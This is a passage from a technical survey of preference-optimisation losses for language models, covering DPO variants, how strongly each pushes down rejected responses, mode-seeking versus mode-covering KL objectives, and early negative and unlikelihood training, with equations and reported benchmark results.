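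Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with pairs of sentiment labels. When each response was a single token, the chosen one became more likely. When both responses continued with the same words after the label, the chosen one became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. However, the measured gradients in those cases did not cross the threshold in the formula, so the theory predicted the direction of the trend but not the point at which the chosen response's probability begins to fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose.

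### Why the rejected response falls faster

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three effects of DPO: a drastic drop in the rejected response's probability, degradation into merely suppressing rejected responses, and dispersion of probability to responses outside the data. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_l)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_w)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}$$

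If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the loss is four times as steep in the rejected probability as in the chosen one. If the rejected probability falls to 0.001 and the chosen one stays at 0.4, the ratio rises to 400. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to it grows without limit, while the derivative with respect to the chosen probability approaches zero.

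This overstates the imbalance, because an optimiser adjusts parameters, not probabilities. When a response is very unlikely, changing its logit barely alters its probability, which offsets the steepness. In the simple softmax, the gradients on the two logits have opposite signs and the same magnitude, $\beta\sigma(-\beta M)$, which shrinks as training succeeds. But the rejected log-probability still falls by more than the chosen one rises when the chosen response is the more likely of the two. If the chosen logit rises and the rejected logit falls by a small amount $\delta$, the chosen log-probability rises by $\delta(1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l))$ and the rejected one falls by $\delta(1 + \pi(y_w) - \pi(y_l))$. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the rise is $0.7\delta$ and the fall is $1.3\delta$.

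The same objection applies to Yan and colleagues' argument that reward models avoid the problem. They show that a reward model's gradients are balanced with respect to its two rewards, but DPO's gradients are equally balanced with respect to its log-ratios, which serve as its rewards.

Their toy experiment is better evidence because it used a network with shared parameters. The small network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Under DPO, the chosen responses gained probability at first and later lost it, while two responses that appeared in no pair gained. To imitate on-policy data, Yan and colleagues started the chosen and rejected responses at a probability of 0.12 each. The effect was then mild, and the best response peaked at about 0.6. They reason that a rejected response that starts out likely takes longer to vanish, which delays the later stage, when the chosen responses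 lose probability. However, the toy model was trained on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, while a language model is usually trained on each pair only a few times.

### How other losses weight the rejected response

Related losses keep the push on the rejected response but control its strength differently. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) scores each response separately against a reference point $z$. ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) compares the odds $p/(1-p)$ of the two responses, where $p$ is the average probability per token, and adds ordinary supervised training on the chosen one. In the table, $n_l$ is the rejected response's length in tokens, $S$ is SimPO's length-normalised margin, and $O$ is the log of ORPO's odds ratio:

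| Loss | Size of the push on the rejected log-probability | When the push weakens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$ | As the margin grows, never quite to zero |
| IPO | $2\big(\tfrac{1}{2\beta} - M\big)$ | To zero at a margin of $1/(2\beta)$, after which it reverses |
| SimPO | $\tfrac{\beta}{n_l}\,\sigma(\gamma - S)$ | As $S$ passes the target $\gamma$ |
| KTO | $\lambda_l\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, with $u = \beta(z - a_l)$ | When the response is far below or far above $z$ |
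| ORPO | $\tfrac{\lambda}{n_l(1-p_l)}\,\sigma(-O)$ | As the odds ratio grows |

*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) explains that IPO sets a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the margin. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so log-ratios of −10 for the chosen response and −40 for the rejected one would give a much higher loss than no training. But log-ratios of −10 and −15 would give zero loss, so IPO limits the gap between the responses without preventing the chosen one from becoming less likely.

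SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 400, the chosen response's coefficient is four times as large as the rejected one's. In Yuan and colleagues' analysis, this makes the desired outcome easier to reach when lengths differ a lot. They draw no general conclusion about KTO, because its balance depends on two separate settings, $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$. ORPO's supervised term has constant strength, so it keeps raising the chosen response's probability after the contrastive term has weakened.

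### Repairs

*DPO-Positive*, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference policy:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[a_w - a_l - \lambda \max(0, -a_w)\big]\Big)$$

*Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) gives the range of $\lambda$ in the original work as 5 to 500. With $\lambda = 5$, log-ratios of −10 for the chosen response and −40 for the rejected one give a loss of 2.13 instead of 0.049. While the penalty is active, the chosen response's coefficient is six times the rejected one's, so entanglement lowers the chosen response's probability only if the inner product exceeds $6\|g_w\|^2$. Cho and colleagues object that training can still reduce the loss by lowering only the rejected response's probability. If the rejected log-ratio fell from −40 to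 −90, the loss would return to 0.049.

One study compared several repairs to DPO on Qwen2.5 models, using IFEval, a test of whether a model follows exact instructions. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 25.3 and DPO-Positive, one of the repairs, scored 26.5. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO-Positive scored slightly lower than DPO, at 72.5 against 72.7.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, instead add a likelihood term on the chosen response:

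$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{n_w}\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

"Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization" adds a term to the DPO loss that raises the likelihood of the chosen response. For the experiment, 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem were sampled from Llama 2 70B Chat, and correct solutions were paired with incorrect ones. After one round of training, DPO alone reached 61.8% accuracy on the test problems, and DPO with the added term reached 73.1%. Supervised training on the chosen solutions before DPO did not help (60.3%), so the likelihood term had to act during preference training.

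Cho and colleagues argue that the added likelihood term soon outweighs the DPO term, because its weight is constant while DPO's shrinks. They say that with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, its weight is at least ten times DPO's. This is true if the term uses the full log-probability, but Pang and colleagues divide the log-probability by the response's length. For a 200-token response, their term starts with a coefficient of 0.005 against DPO's 0.05, and exceeds DPO's only once the margin passes about 29. In Cho and colleagues' tests, the likelihood term helped much less than Pang and colleagues found. It added less than a point on IFEval at either model size and slightly lowered the small model's GSM8K score.

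Two other fixes directly weaken the push on the rejected response. Yan and colleagues' Flex-DPO uses separate $\beta$ values for the chosen and rejected log-ratios. In a poem-writing task with the chosen response's $\beta$ at 0.1, lowering the rejected response's $\beta$ improved results consistently only down to about 0.08. They suggest that with too little push, the method becomes more like supervised fine-tuning.

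Cho and colleagues' Bounded DPO goes further by replacing the rejected response's probability in the loss with an average of the current and reference probabilities. With equal weights, driving the rejected response's probability to zero adds only $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the margin, so nearly all of a large margin must come from raising the chosen response. The downward push on the rejected response also fades as that response becomes unlikely, much as in TOPR. Bounded DPO scored best in their comparison, with 27.2 on IFEval for the small model and 74.3 for the large one. They ran each configuration once, and gaps of one or two points on 541 instructions could be chance. Still, these results give no evidence that DPO needs an unlimited push against the rejected response.

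Mao and colleagues' *bidirectional negative feedback* (BNF) loss does without the contrast between paired responses. Supervised training compares the model's output at each position with a target that gives the actual token a probability of 1. BNF changes that target to

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right)$$

and divides the remainder among the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. For a rejected response it reverses the sign of the loss. Once a rejected token is less likely than under the reference policy, the push on its logit is proportional to $\pi_\theta(1-\pi_{\text{ref}})/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the token began at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.1, the push has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1, whereas plain gradient ascent would have strengthened it to 0.9.

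Mao and colleagues compared BNF with models that SimPO's developers had trained on the same data. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge model prefers an answer to GPT-4's, here with a correction for length. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) combines a DPO-like loss without a reference policy with a likelihood term. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Loss | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
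| Before preference training | 33.9 | 78.5 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 70.5 |
| SimPO | 52.2 | 56.6 |
| IPO | 50.1 | 79.9 |
| KTO | 45.4 | 78.8 |
| CPO | 44.6 | 79.2 |
| BNF | 54.8 | 77.0 |

DPO and SimPO, whose push against the rejected response never reaches zero, lost the most mathematical ability here. BNF kept most of it but improved chat less than DPO did. This pattern didn't hold on the other two models. On Mistral 7B, IPO lowered the GSM8K score by seven points and DPO lowered it by less than one. On Gemma 2 9B, DPO raised the score slightly.

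### Whether the loss needs a rejected response at all

Pang and colleagues' experiment is also a rough test of what the rejected responses contribute. Supervised training on the chosen solutions alone reached 65.2%, about eight points below DPO with the likelihood term. Doubling the supervised data raised this only to 66.9%, so little of the gap is due to supervised training having less data. Supervised training also made the incorrect solutions more likely, since they share much of their text with the correct ones.

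Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied pairs in which the chosen response is fixed and the rejected one comes from the current policy. When $\beta$ is small, the weight $\sigma(-\beta M)$ is close to one half for every pair. The rejected term is then roughly an unweighted average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy's own samples, which is zero by the zero-mean identity. This leaves supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a weak pull towards the reference policy.

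Their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was consistent with this. On AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark judged by a model, this form of DPO scored 37.6 and supervised training on the same chosen responses scored 35.8, both up from 12.7. On a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

With stored pairs, too, the chosen response mattered more than the rejected one. Raising its quality while keeping the quality gap constant added 7 to 9 points, whereas widening the gap with a worse rejected response added about one. The second result shows only that a moderately bad rejected response works about as well as a very bad one. It doesn't show that the rejected term is unnecessary, because every run had one.

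The source of the chosen responses may explain much of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues picked the best of several responses, many of them written by other models, so their model could learn a lot by imitating the chosen ones. Pang and colleagues' model had written nearly all of its chosen solutions itself, so it had less to learn from imitating them, and the rejected solutions could contribute more. But the tasks and models also differed, and neither team varied the source of the chosen responses while holding the rest fixed.

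*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds negative pressure instead of removing it. It keeps the pairwise loss and also lowers the probability of the response that the reference policy produces when it always picks the most likely next token. Because that response is already likely, penalizing it should tend to spread probability out.

The usefulness of the rejected term may also change during training. Wang and colleagues took the responses of a fully trained DPO model and checked, at earlier points in training, whether the chosen and rejected halves of the gradient each moved the model towards them. On prompts like those in the training data, the chosen half accounted for most of the movement. On prompts from a different dataset, the chosen half contributed more at first and the rejected half contributed more later. Removing the rejected half early in training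 lowered the win rate, even though at that stage it was moving the model away from the final responses. Wang and colleagues infer that the rejected half restrains the chosen half early in training.

They then built a schedule that starts with most of the weight on the chosen half and gradually shifts it to the rejected half, and this beat standard DPO on every model they tried. The result seems to conflict with their removal test, since the schedule also weakens the rejected half early. But it strengthens the chosen half at the same time, up to double its usual weight, so the two experiments don't make the same change.

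## Theory: mode-seeking and mode-covering objectives

The losses compared so far act on one or two responses at a time. Whether an objective is mode-seeking depends on the whole distribution. A *mode* of a target distribution is a response, or a cluster of similar responses, with high probability. For a policy $\pi$ and a target $q$, the two divergences are

$$\text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|q) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad \text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(q\|\pi) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

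Reverse KL averages over the responses the policy produces. It is large when the policy often produces responses that are unlikely under the target, but a good response that the policy never produces adds nothing to it. Forward KL averages over the target's responses, so it becomes very large if the policy misses any of them. If the target gives A and B a probability of 0.45 each and C 0.10, a policy that always answers A has a reverse KL of 0.80 and an infinite forward KL.

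### Where each divergence comes from

The KL-regularised goal is itself a reverse KL in disguise, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] + \beta\log Z = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

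Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, maximising the objective means minimising the reverse KL to the optimal policy $\pi^*$. This divergence is different from the one in the penalty, which measures distance from the reference policy.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that this holds only with a KL penalty, which not all training on checkable tasks uses. Without the penalty, and with rewards of 0 and 1, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, no matter how many different correct answers it produces.

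Weighted likelihood on stored data leads to the other divergence. If the responses come from a distribution $\mu$ and each has a weight $F(y) \ge 0$, then

$$-\sum_y \mu(y)F(y)\log\pi(y) = W\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_F\|\pi) + H(q_F)\big], \qquad q_F(y) = \frac{\mu(y)F(y)}{W}$$

where $W$ makes $q_F$ sum to one and the entropy $H(q_F)$ doesn't depend on the policy. The weights determine the target. If the reference policy wrote the data and the weights are $\exp(r/\beta)$, as in offline RWR, then $q_F$ is exactly $\pi^*$. SFT on chosen responses instead aims at the distribution of chosen responses, and best-of-N fine-tuning at the distribution of winners. A comparison of PPO with offline best-of-N therefore changes the target as well as the direction of the divergence.

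### The first steps towards a shared target

Tajwar and colleagues worked out how one gradient step on each divergence changes the logits when every response has its own. With current probabilities $p$ and target $q$, the changes are

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(q_i - p_i), \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\, p_i\left[\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} + \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\right]$$

The factor $p_i$ makes the reverse update small for any response that is currently rare. Suppose that A and B are good, C is bad, the policy mostly answers C, and $\eta = 1$:

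| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Target probability | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Logit change, forward KL | +0.35 | +0.43 | −0.78 |
| Logit change, reverse KL | +0.32 | +0.10 | −0.42 |

Forward KL raises B most, because B is furthest below its target. Reverse KL raises A's logit three times as far as B's. But reverse KL is not faster overall here. After this step A and B together have a probability of 0.30 under forward KL and 0.22 under reverse KL. Repeating the step gives these probabilities for A, B and C:

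| Steps | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25, 0.05, 0.70 | 0.19, 0.03, 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.48, 0.23, 0.30 | 0.67, 0.06, 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.44, 0.42, 0.14 | 0.59, 0.23, 0.18 |

By the fourth step, both policies have removed a similar amount of probability from C, but the reverse-KL policy is 11 times as likely to answer A as B. This concentration on A is temporary, since both policies eventually reach the target. Tajwar and colleagues argue that the early steps matter in practice because developers usually stop training before convergence to avoid overfitting.

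Temporary concentration isn't necessarily useful. If the starting policy is also the reference policy, B must have a higher reward than A, because the target multiplies B's probability by 22.5 and A's by only 4.5. With $\beta = 1$ and C's reward set to 0, A's reward is 3.7 and B's is 5.3. After four steps, the expected reward is 2.95 under forward KL and 2.77 under reverse KL, which has concentrated on A, the second-best answer. A larger step size for reverse KL could change that order, since the same $\eta$ need not be equivalent for the two losses.

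### What the theorem and lemmas establish

Tajwar and colleagues use these updates to derive a theorem that compares how the two divergences change the log-probability of one response relative to another. The theorem applies to a single exact step with independent logits and has three cases.

In one case, two responses have the same current probability $p$ but different targets $q_1 > q_2$. Reverse KL separates them by $\eta p\log(q_1/q_2)$ and forward KL by $\eta(q_1 - q_2)$, so reverse KL separates them more only if $p$ exceeds a threshold that lies between the two targets. With both responses at 0.30 and targets of 0.10 and 0.01, the separations are $0.69\eta$ for reverse KL and $0.09\eta$ for forward KL. With both at 0.05 and targets of 0.60 and 0.20, they are $0.05\eta$ and $0.40\eta$. Reverse KL therefore quickly separates responses that the policy produces too often, but is slow to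 separate good responses that it rarely produces. This is in tension with the experimental finding by Tajwar and colleagues, discussed later, that on-policy sampling and negative gradients help most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference policy.

In the other two cases, the responses have the same target probability but different current probabilities. If both are far below target, reverse KL favours the likelier one, as it favoured A over B. If both are far above target, reverse KL cuts the likelier one more sharply, relative to the other, than forward KL does.

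Three lemmas then connect the divergences to training methods. The simplest is the result above, that offline weighted likelihood minimises a forward KL. Another is that on-policy RL and on-policy weighted likelihood are both reverse-KL methods, and hence mode-seeking. Its proof starts by assuming that both optimise the KL-regularised objective. That is doubtful for weighted likelihood, because with on-policy samples and fixed weights the average update is the gradient of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[F]$, which contains no KL term.

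Positive-only on-policy methods do concentrate the policy, but they do so through repeated reweighting. Suppose a developer, starting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, samples from the policy, weights the responses by $\exp(r/\beta)$, fits the policy to them exactly, and repeats. After $k$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(kr/\beta)$, which is the optimal policy for a KL penalty of $\beta/k$. Each round minimises a forward KL and uses only positive weights, yet puts more probability on the highest-reward responses.

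Mode-seeking and the negative gradient are different properties, since reverse KL doesn't require negative coefficients. In the example, the on-policy coefficients $\log(q_i/p_i)$ are 1.50 for A, 3.11 for B and −2.17 for C. Adding 3 to each makes them all positive and, by the zero-mean identity, leaves the average update unchanged. So an experiment that removes negative coefficients from on-policy training doesn't necessarily remove mode-seeking.

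The remaining lemma concerns offline contrastive losses, and it is the one that the hypothesis most needs. It asserts that for any model there is *some* dataset on which adding the negative term widens the margin at least as much as leaving it out. In the notation used earlier for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, a negative term with coefficient $c_2$ adds

$$\eta\, c_2\big(\|g_l\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

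to the margin in one small step. The proof averages over rejected responses drawn from the policy. The inner product then averages to zero, so the expression must be positive for at least one of them. Nothing in this guarantees that a developer's actual dataset contains such responses.

The margin can also widen without probability concentrating on a mode. In the earlier softmax example, a DPO pair with B chosen and C rejected took probability away from A, the most likely response. The lemma also shows that the chosen response becomes more likely if the inner product of the two gradients is zero or negative, but pairs that share much of their wording often violate this condition.

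### Whether the direction of the divergence decides diversity

The standard illustration of mode-seeking uses a target with two peaks and a policy that can have only one, such as a single Gaussian. Minimizing reverse KL fits the policy to one peak, while minimizing forward KL spreads it over both peaks and the gap between them. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) repeated this comparison with a policy that could represent the target, and both divergences recovered both peaks. They argue that the diversity of a flexible, fully trained policy depends on the target, not on the direction of the KL.

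The target is easy to examine, because the constant $Z$ cancels in a ratio:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by more than $10^{43}$ in favour of the better response. If the rewards are equal, the second term vanishes and the ratio stays at its reference value for any $\beta$, so a correct answer that starts out five times rarer than another remains five times rarer.

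When both terms are non-zero, $\beta$ determines which response is more probable. In a small simulation, one good region had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and another had a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the more probable region changes at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$, and in the simulation it changed between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

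This qualifies the more optimistic account by Korbak and colleagues, who credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's diversity. Pure reward maximisation would, as they say, put all the probability on the top-scoring responses, but adding a very small penalty has almost the same effect. The conference version of the abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) gives the regulariser a larger role than the earlier version did, since the regulariser determines both the shape of the target distribution and the divergence that training minimises.

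GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, with a reward of 1 for either "1" or "2". All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, most often "1", which the base model already favoured. In their theory, the target distribution keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s when the rewards are equal. Unless that ratio was already extreme, the collapse must therefore come partly from training on finite samples, as in the bandits that settled on an early choice.

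Their remedy, MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation), changes only the rewards. It picks the likeliest good response in the batch as an anchor, $z$, and gives every other good response the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

The bonus exactly cancels the reference policy's bias. If $z$ is five times as likely as $y$ under the reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the bonus is 0.16. In the integer task, many runs with MARA produced 1s and 2s about equally often.

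On open-ended chat questions with Qwen3-1.7B, they compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE that uses the average reward of the other samples as its baseline. A second reward model scored the answers to a separate set of questions:

| Method | Score | Functionally distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
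| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 on the scores and 0.25 on the counts, so only the last row differs clearly from the others. Every method also scored below the untrained model on another measure of diversity, based on the meaning of the answers. Still, MARA ran inside an RLOO-style algorithm with its negative coefficients intact. In the integer task too, changing the target restored diversity without changing the direction of the main divergence.

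### DPO as a forward-KL method

Tajwar and colleagues class DPO as mode-seeking because it has a negative gradient. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) conclude the opposite, that DPO minimises a forward KL and is "mean-seeking".

A single pair shows why. If judges prefer the first response with probability $P$, the expected DPO loss is

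$$-P\log\sigma(\beta M) - (1-P)\log\sigma(-\beta M)$$

which is the forward KL from the judges' choice to the model's implied choice, plus a constant. The same loss pushes one response down whenever the model ranks it too high, so a forward-KL loss can have a negative gradient. The divergence here runs over which of two responses wins, not over everything that the model might write. Ji and colleagues extend the claim to the full distribution, with $\pi^*$ as the target.

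Their method, EXO (efficient exact optimisation), swaps the two arguments of the KL divergence. It takes several responses from the SFT model, forms one distribution over them from the policy's log-ratios and another from the rewards, and minimises the reverse KL between the two. They prove that, with enough samples, this improves the policy in the same direction as KL-regularised RL, whatever the policy's architecture. The responses can all come from the SFT model, so reverse KL doesn't require on-policy sampling either.

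Replacing forward KL with reverse KL has a drawback, at least in the pairwise case. Suppose that $P = 0.8$ but the model is confidently wrong, with $\beta M = -4$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\beta M$ has size 0.78 for forward KL and 0.10 for reverse KL. As in the three-response example, reverse KL is slow to promote an outcome to which the model assigns low probability.

Ji and colleagues report that EXO did better than both DPO and PPO on summarisation, dialogue and instruction following. EXO and DPO both push down badly rated responses, so the presence of a negative gradient alone can't explain EXO's gain over DPO. Ji and colleagues' explanation relies on the policy being unable to represent $\pi^*$, since with unlimited capacity both directions of the KL divergence give the same answer. GX-Chen and colleagues treat language models as flexible enough for the textbook intuition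 about mode-seeking and mode-covering to fail. It remains unclear how closely a real model can match $\pi^*$, because a network that could fit any distribution for one prompt still has to fit thousands of prompts with the same weights.

### Changing the penalty

A third option is to keep the pairwise loss and replace the penalty that DPO inherits. *F-divergences* are a family of measures of the difference between two distributions, and both directions of KL belong to it. Each member implies a different formula for the optimal policy, and so a different expression to stand in for the reward. With a forward KL penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, GX-Chen and colleagues give the solution as

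$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ exceeds every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\Lambda - \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, and $\Lambda$ cancels between the two responses of a pair, just as $Z$ does in DPO. The resulting loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)}\right)$$

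This variant keeps the negative gradient but changes its strength. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the chosen response held at its reference probability, the push on the rejected log-probability is:

| Rejected probability relative to the reference | DPO | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.044 | 0.289 |
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.0005 |

The push grows at first and then almost stops, because the forward KL term heavily penalizes dropping any response that the reference policy produces. DPO's push continues for much longer.

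However, a forward KL penalty does not make the whole objective mode-covering. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the penalised reward is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that A is wrong (reward 0) while B and C are correct (reward 1). With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy is about (0.06, 0.71, 0.24) under the forward penalty and (0.00, 0.75, 0.25) under the reverse one. The forward penalty leaves more probability on the wrong answer, but B remains three times as likely as C under both penalties.

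*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues for using other f-divergences in RL with checkable rewards. It focuses on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass@k often falls during such training even as the success rate of single attempts rises.

### Methods that aim to cover the modes

If mode-seeking explained the gain from on-policy training, training with a mode-covering objective should lose part of that gain. Generative distributional control is a counterexample. It minimises the forward KL to a chosen target, which is a mode-covering objective, and Korbak and colleagues report results comparable to those of KL-regularised RL.

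Another approach reweights the policy's own samples. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames collapse on the expected-reward objective, with the KL penalty merely opposing it, and proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. If those weights stay fixed during an update, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{r(y)}{\pi(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

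If rewards are non-negative, weighting each on-policy sample by its reward divided by its probability gives, in expectation, the forward-KL update towards a target proportional to the reward. On-policy training can therefore be mode-covering and use no negative gradients. However, a response with probability 0.0001 gets a weight of 10,000 times its reward, so the rare samples that matter most also make the updates very noisy.

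*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids such weights by matching distributions within each group of samples. Its method, DMPO (distribution-matching policy optimisation), applies a softmax to the group's rewards to get target shares, and to the policy's average log-probabilities per token to get current shares. It adds the squared difference between the two to the GRPO loss. In a group with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and a temperature of 1, each right answer has a target share of 0.37 and each wrong one 0.13. If the current shares are all 0.25, the new term raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones, so it has a negative gradient too.

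They tested DMPO on hard combinatorial problems, such as finding short routes, where a model can find a valid solution without finding a good one. The quality ratio compares a solution's value with that of a standard heuristic solver, and counts invalid solutions as zero:

| Test | GRPO (%) | DMPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality ratio, problems in text | 40.1 | 43.9 |
| Quality ratio, problems in images | 38.4 | 43.1 |
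| Accuracy, six mathematics benchmarks | 42.5 | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues attribute DMPO's gains to mode-covering, but the method differs considerably from forward KL. Its samples come from the policy, so it can't restore a good response that the policy has stopped producing, and its loss is a squared error. Training with the matching term alone scored 38.5 on the image problems, about the same as GRPO, so the improvement needed both terms. DMPO's policy also had lower entropy than GRPO's, so its token choices were less varied. Li and colleagues interpret this as "structured diversity", but the scores in the table measure the quality of solutions, not how many different ones the model can find.

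## Early experiments with losses that lower the probability of unwanted text

Four years before DPO, researchers were training language models to assign lower probability to unwanted text. They wanted to stop chatbots from repeating themselves, contradicting themselves or insulting people. They weren't trying to explain the gains from on-policy training, and few of their experiments had the controls needed to explain them. But several experiments applied a negative gradient to text that the model had just written, so their results are relevant to whether negative gradients help by concentrating probability.

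### Lowering the log-probability directly

Dialogue models of the time often gave the same dull reply to many prompts. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, a model trained by imitation gave its most common reply 37% of the time. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, tracked how often each reply had appeared in recent batches and lowered the log-probability of any reply whose frequency exceeded a threshold. They paired each of these updates with one that raised the log-probability of the human reply to the same prompt.

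Their derivation amounts to REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for an unwanted reply and 0 for any other. Adding 1 to both rewards leaves the expected update unchanged, by the zero-mean identity, so penalizing unwanted sampled replies has the same expected effect as rewarding all the others. The identity doesn't apply to the experiment, because the model generated its replies by *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely next token, instead of by sampling.

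With a threshold of 1%, the model's most common reply on Switchboard fell from 37.4% to 9.8% of its replies, close to the 10.0% among human replies. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human text, rose only from 42.8 to 44.3. Human judges preferred the retrained model's replies on Switchboard by 36% to 18%, with the rest tied. On film subtitles, the split was 23% to 19% over 300 replies, a difference that could be due to chance.

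The main comparison was with the model before negative training, so no run isolates the effect of the extra imitation steps. He and Glass also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), which rewards the model for replies that a second network mistakes for human ones. It raised the most common reply's share on Switchboard to 49%. They suggest that the GAN failed because it gives the model's own samples a positive gradient. But a positive gradient on some replies can lower the probability of others, because the probabilities must sum to one. The GAN would also have failed if the second network's scores were uninformative.

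Negative training had a side effect similar to the entanglement problem later seen in DPO. Every penalised reply ended with the same end-of-sentence token, so training also made that token less likely, and the model wrote long, ungrammatical replies. He and Glass had to cut the penalty on that token to a tenth.

In another experiment, the negatives were 500 hand-written hostile sentences, such as "you are stupid". A search algorithm looked for prompts that made the current model give one of these sentences a high probability, and training lowered that probability until the sentence no longer counted as a hit. On Switchboard, the hit rate fell from 27.8% to 3.8%. On a separate list of similar sentences, it fell from 27.6% to 13.4%, and to 2.6% when training included 2,000 paraphrases. Training against some sentences therefore also made related ones less likely, which was useful here because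 those were unwanted too.

### Unlikelihood training

A few months later, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed a gentler loss for an unwanted token $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\log\big(1 - p(c)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_c & \text{if } i = c \\ -\dfrac{p_c}{1-p_c}\,p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

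This is the gradient of plain log-probability descent multiplied by the token's odds, $p_c/(1-p_c)$. The multiplication reverses how the push changes as the token becomes rare:

| Probability of the unwanted token | Push on its logit, plain descent | Push on its logit, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

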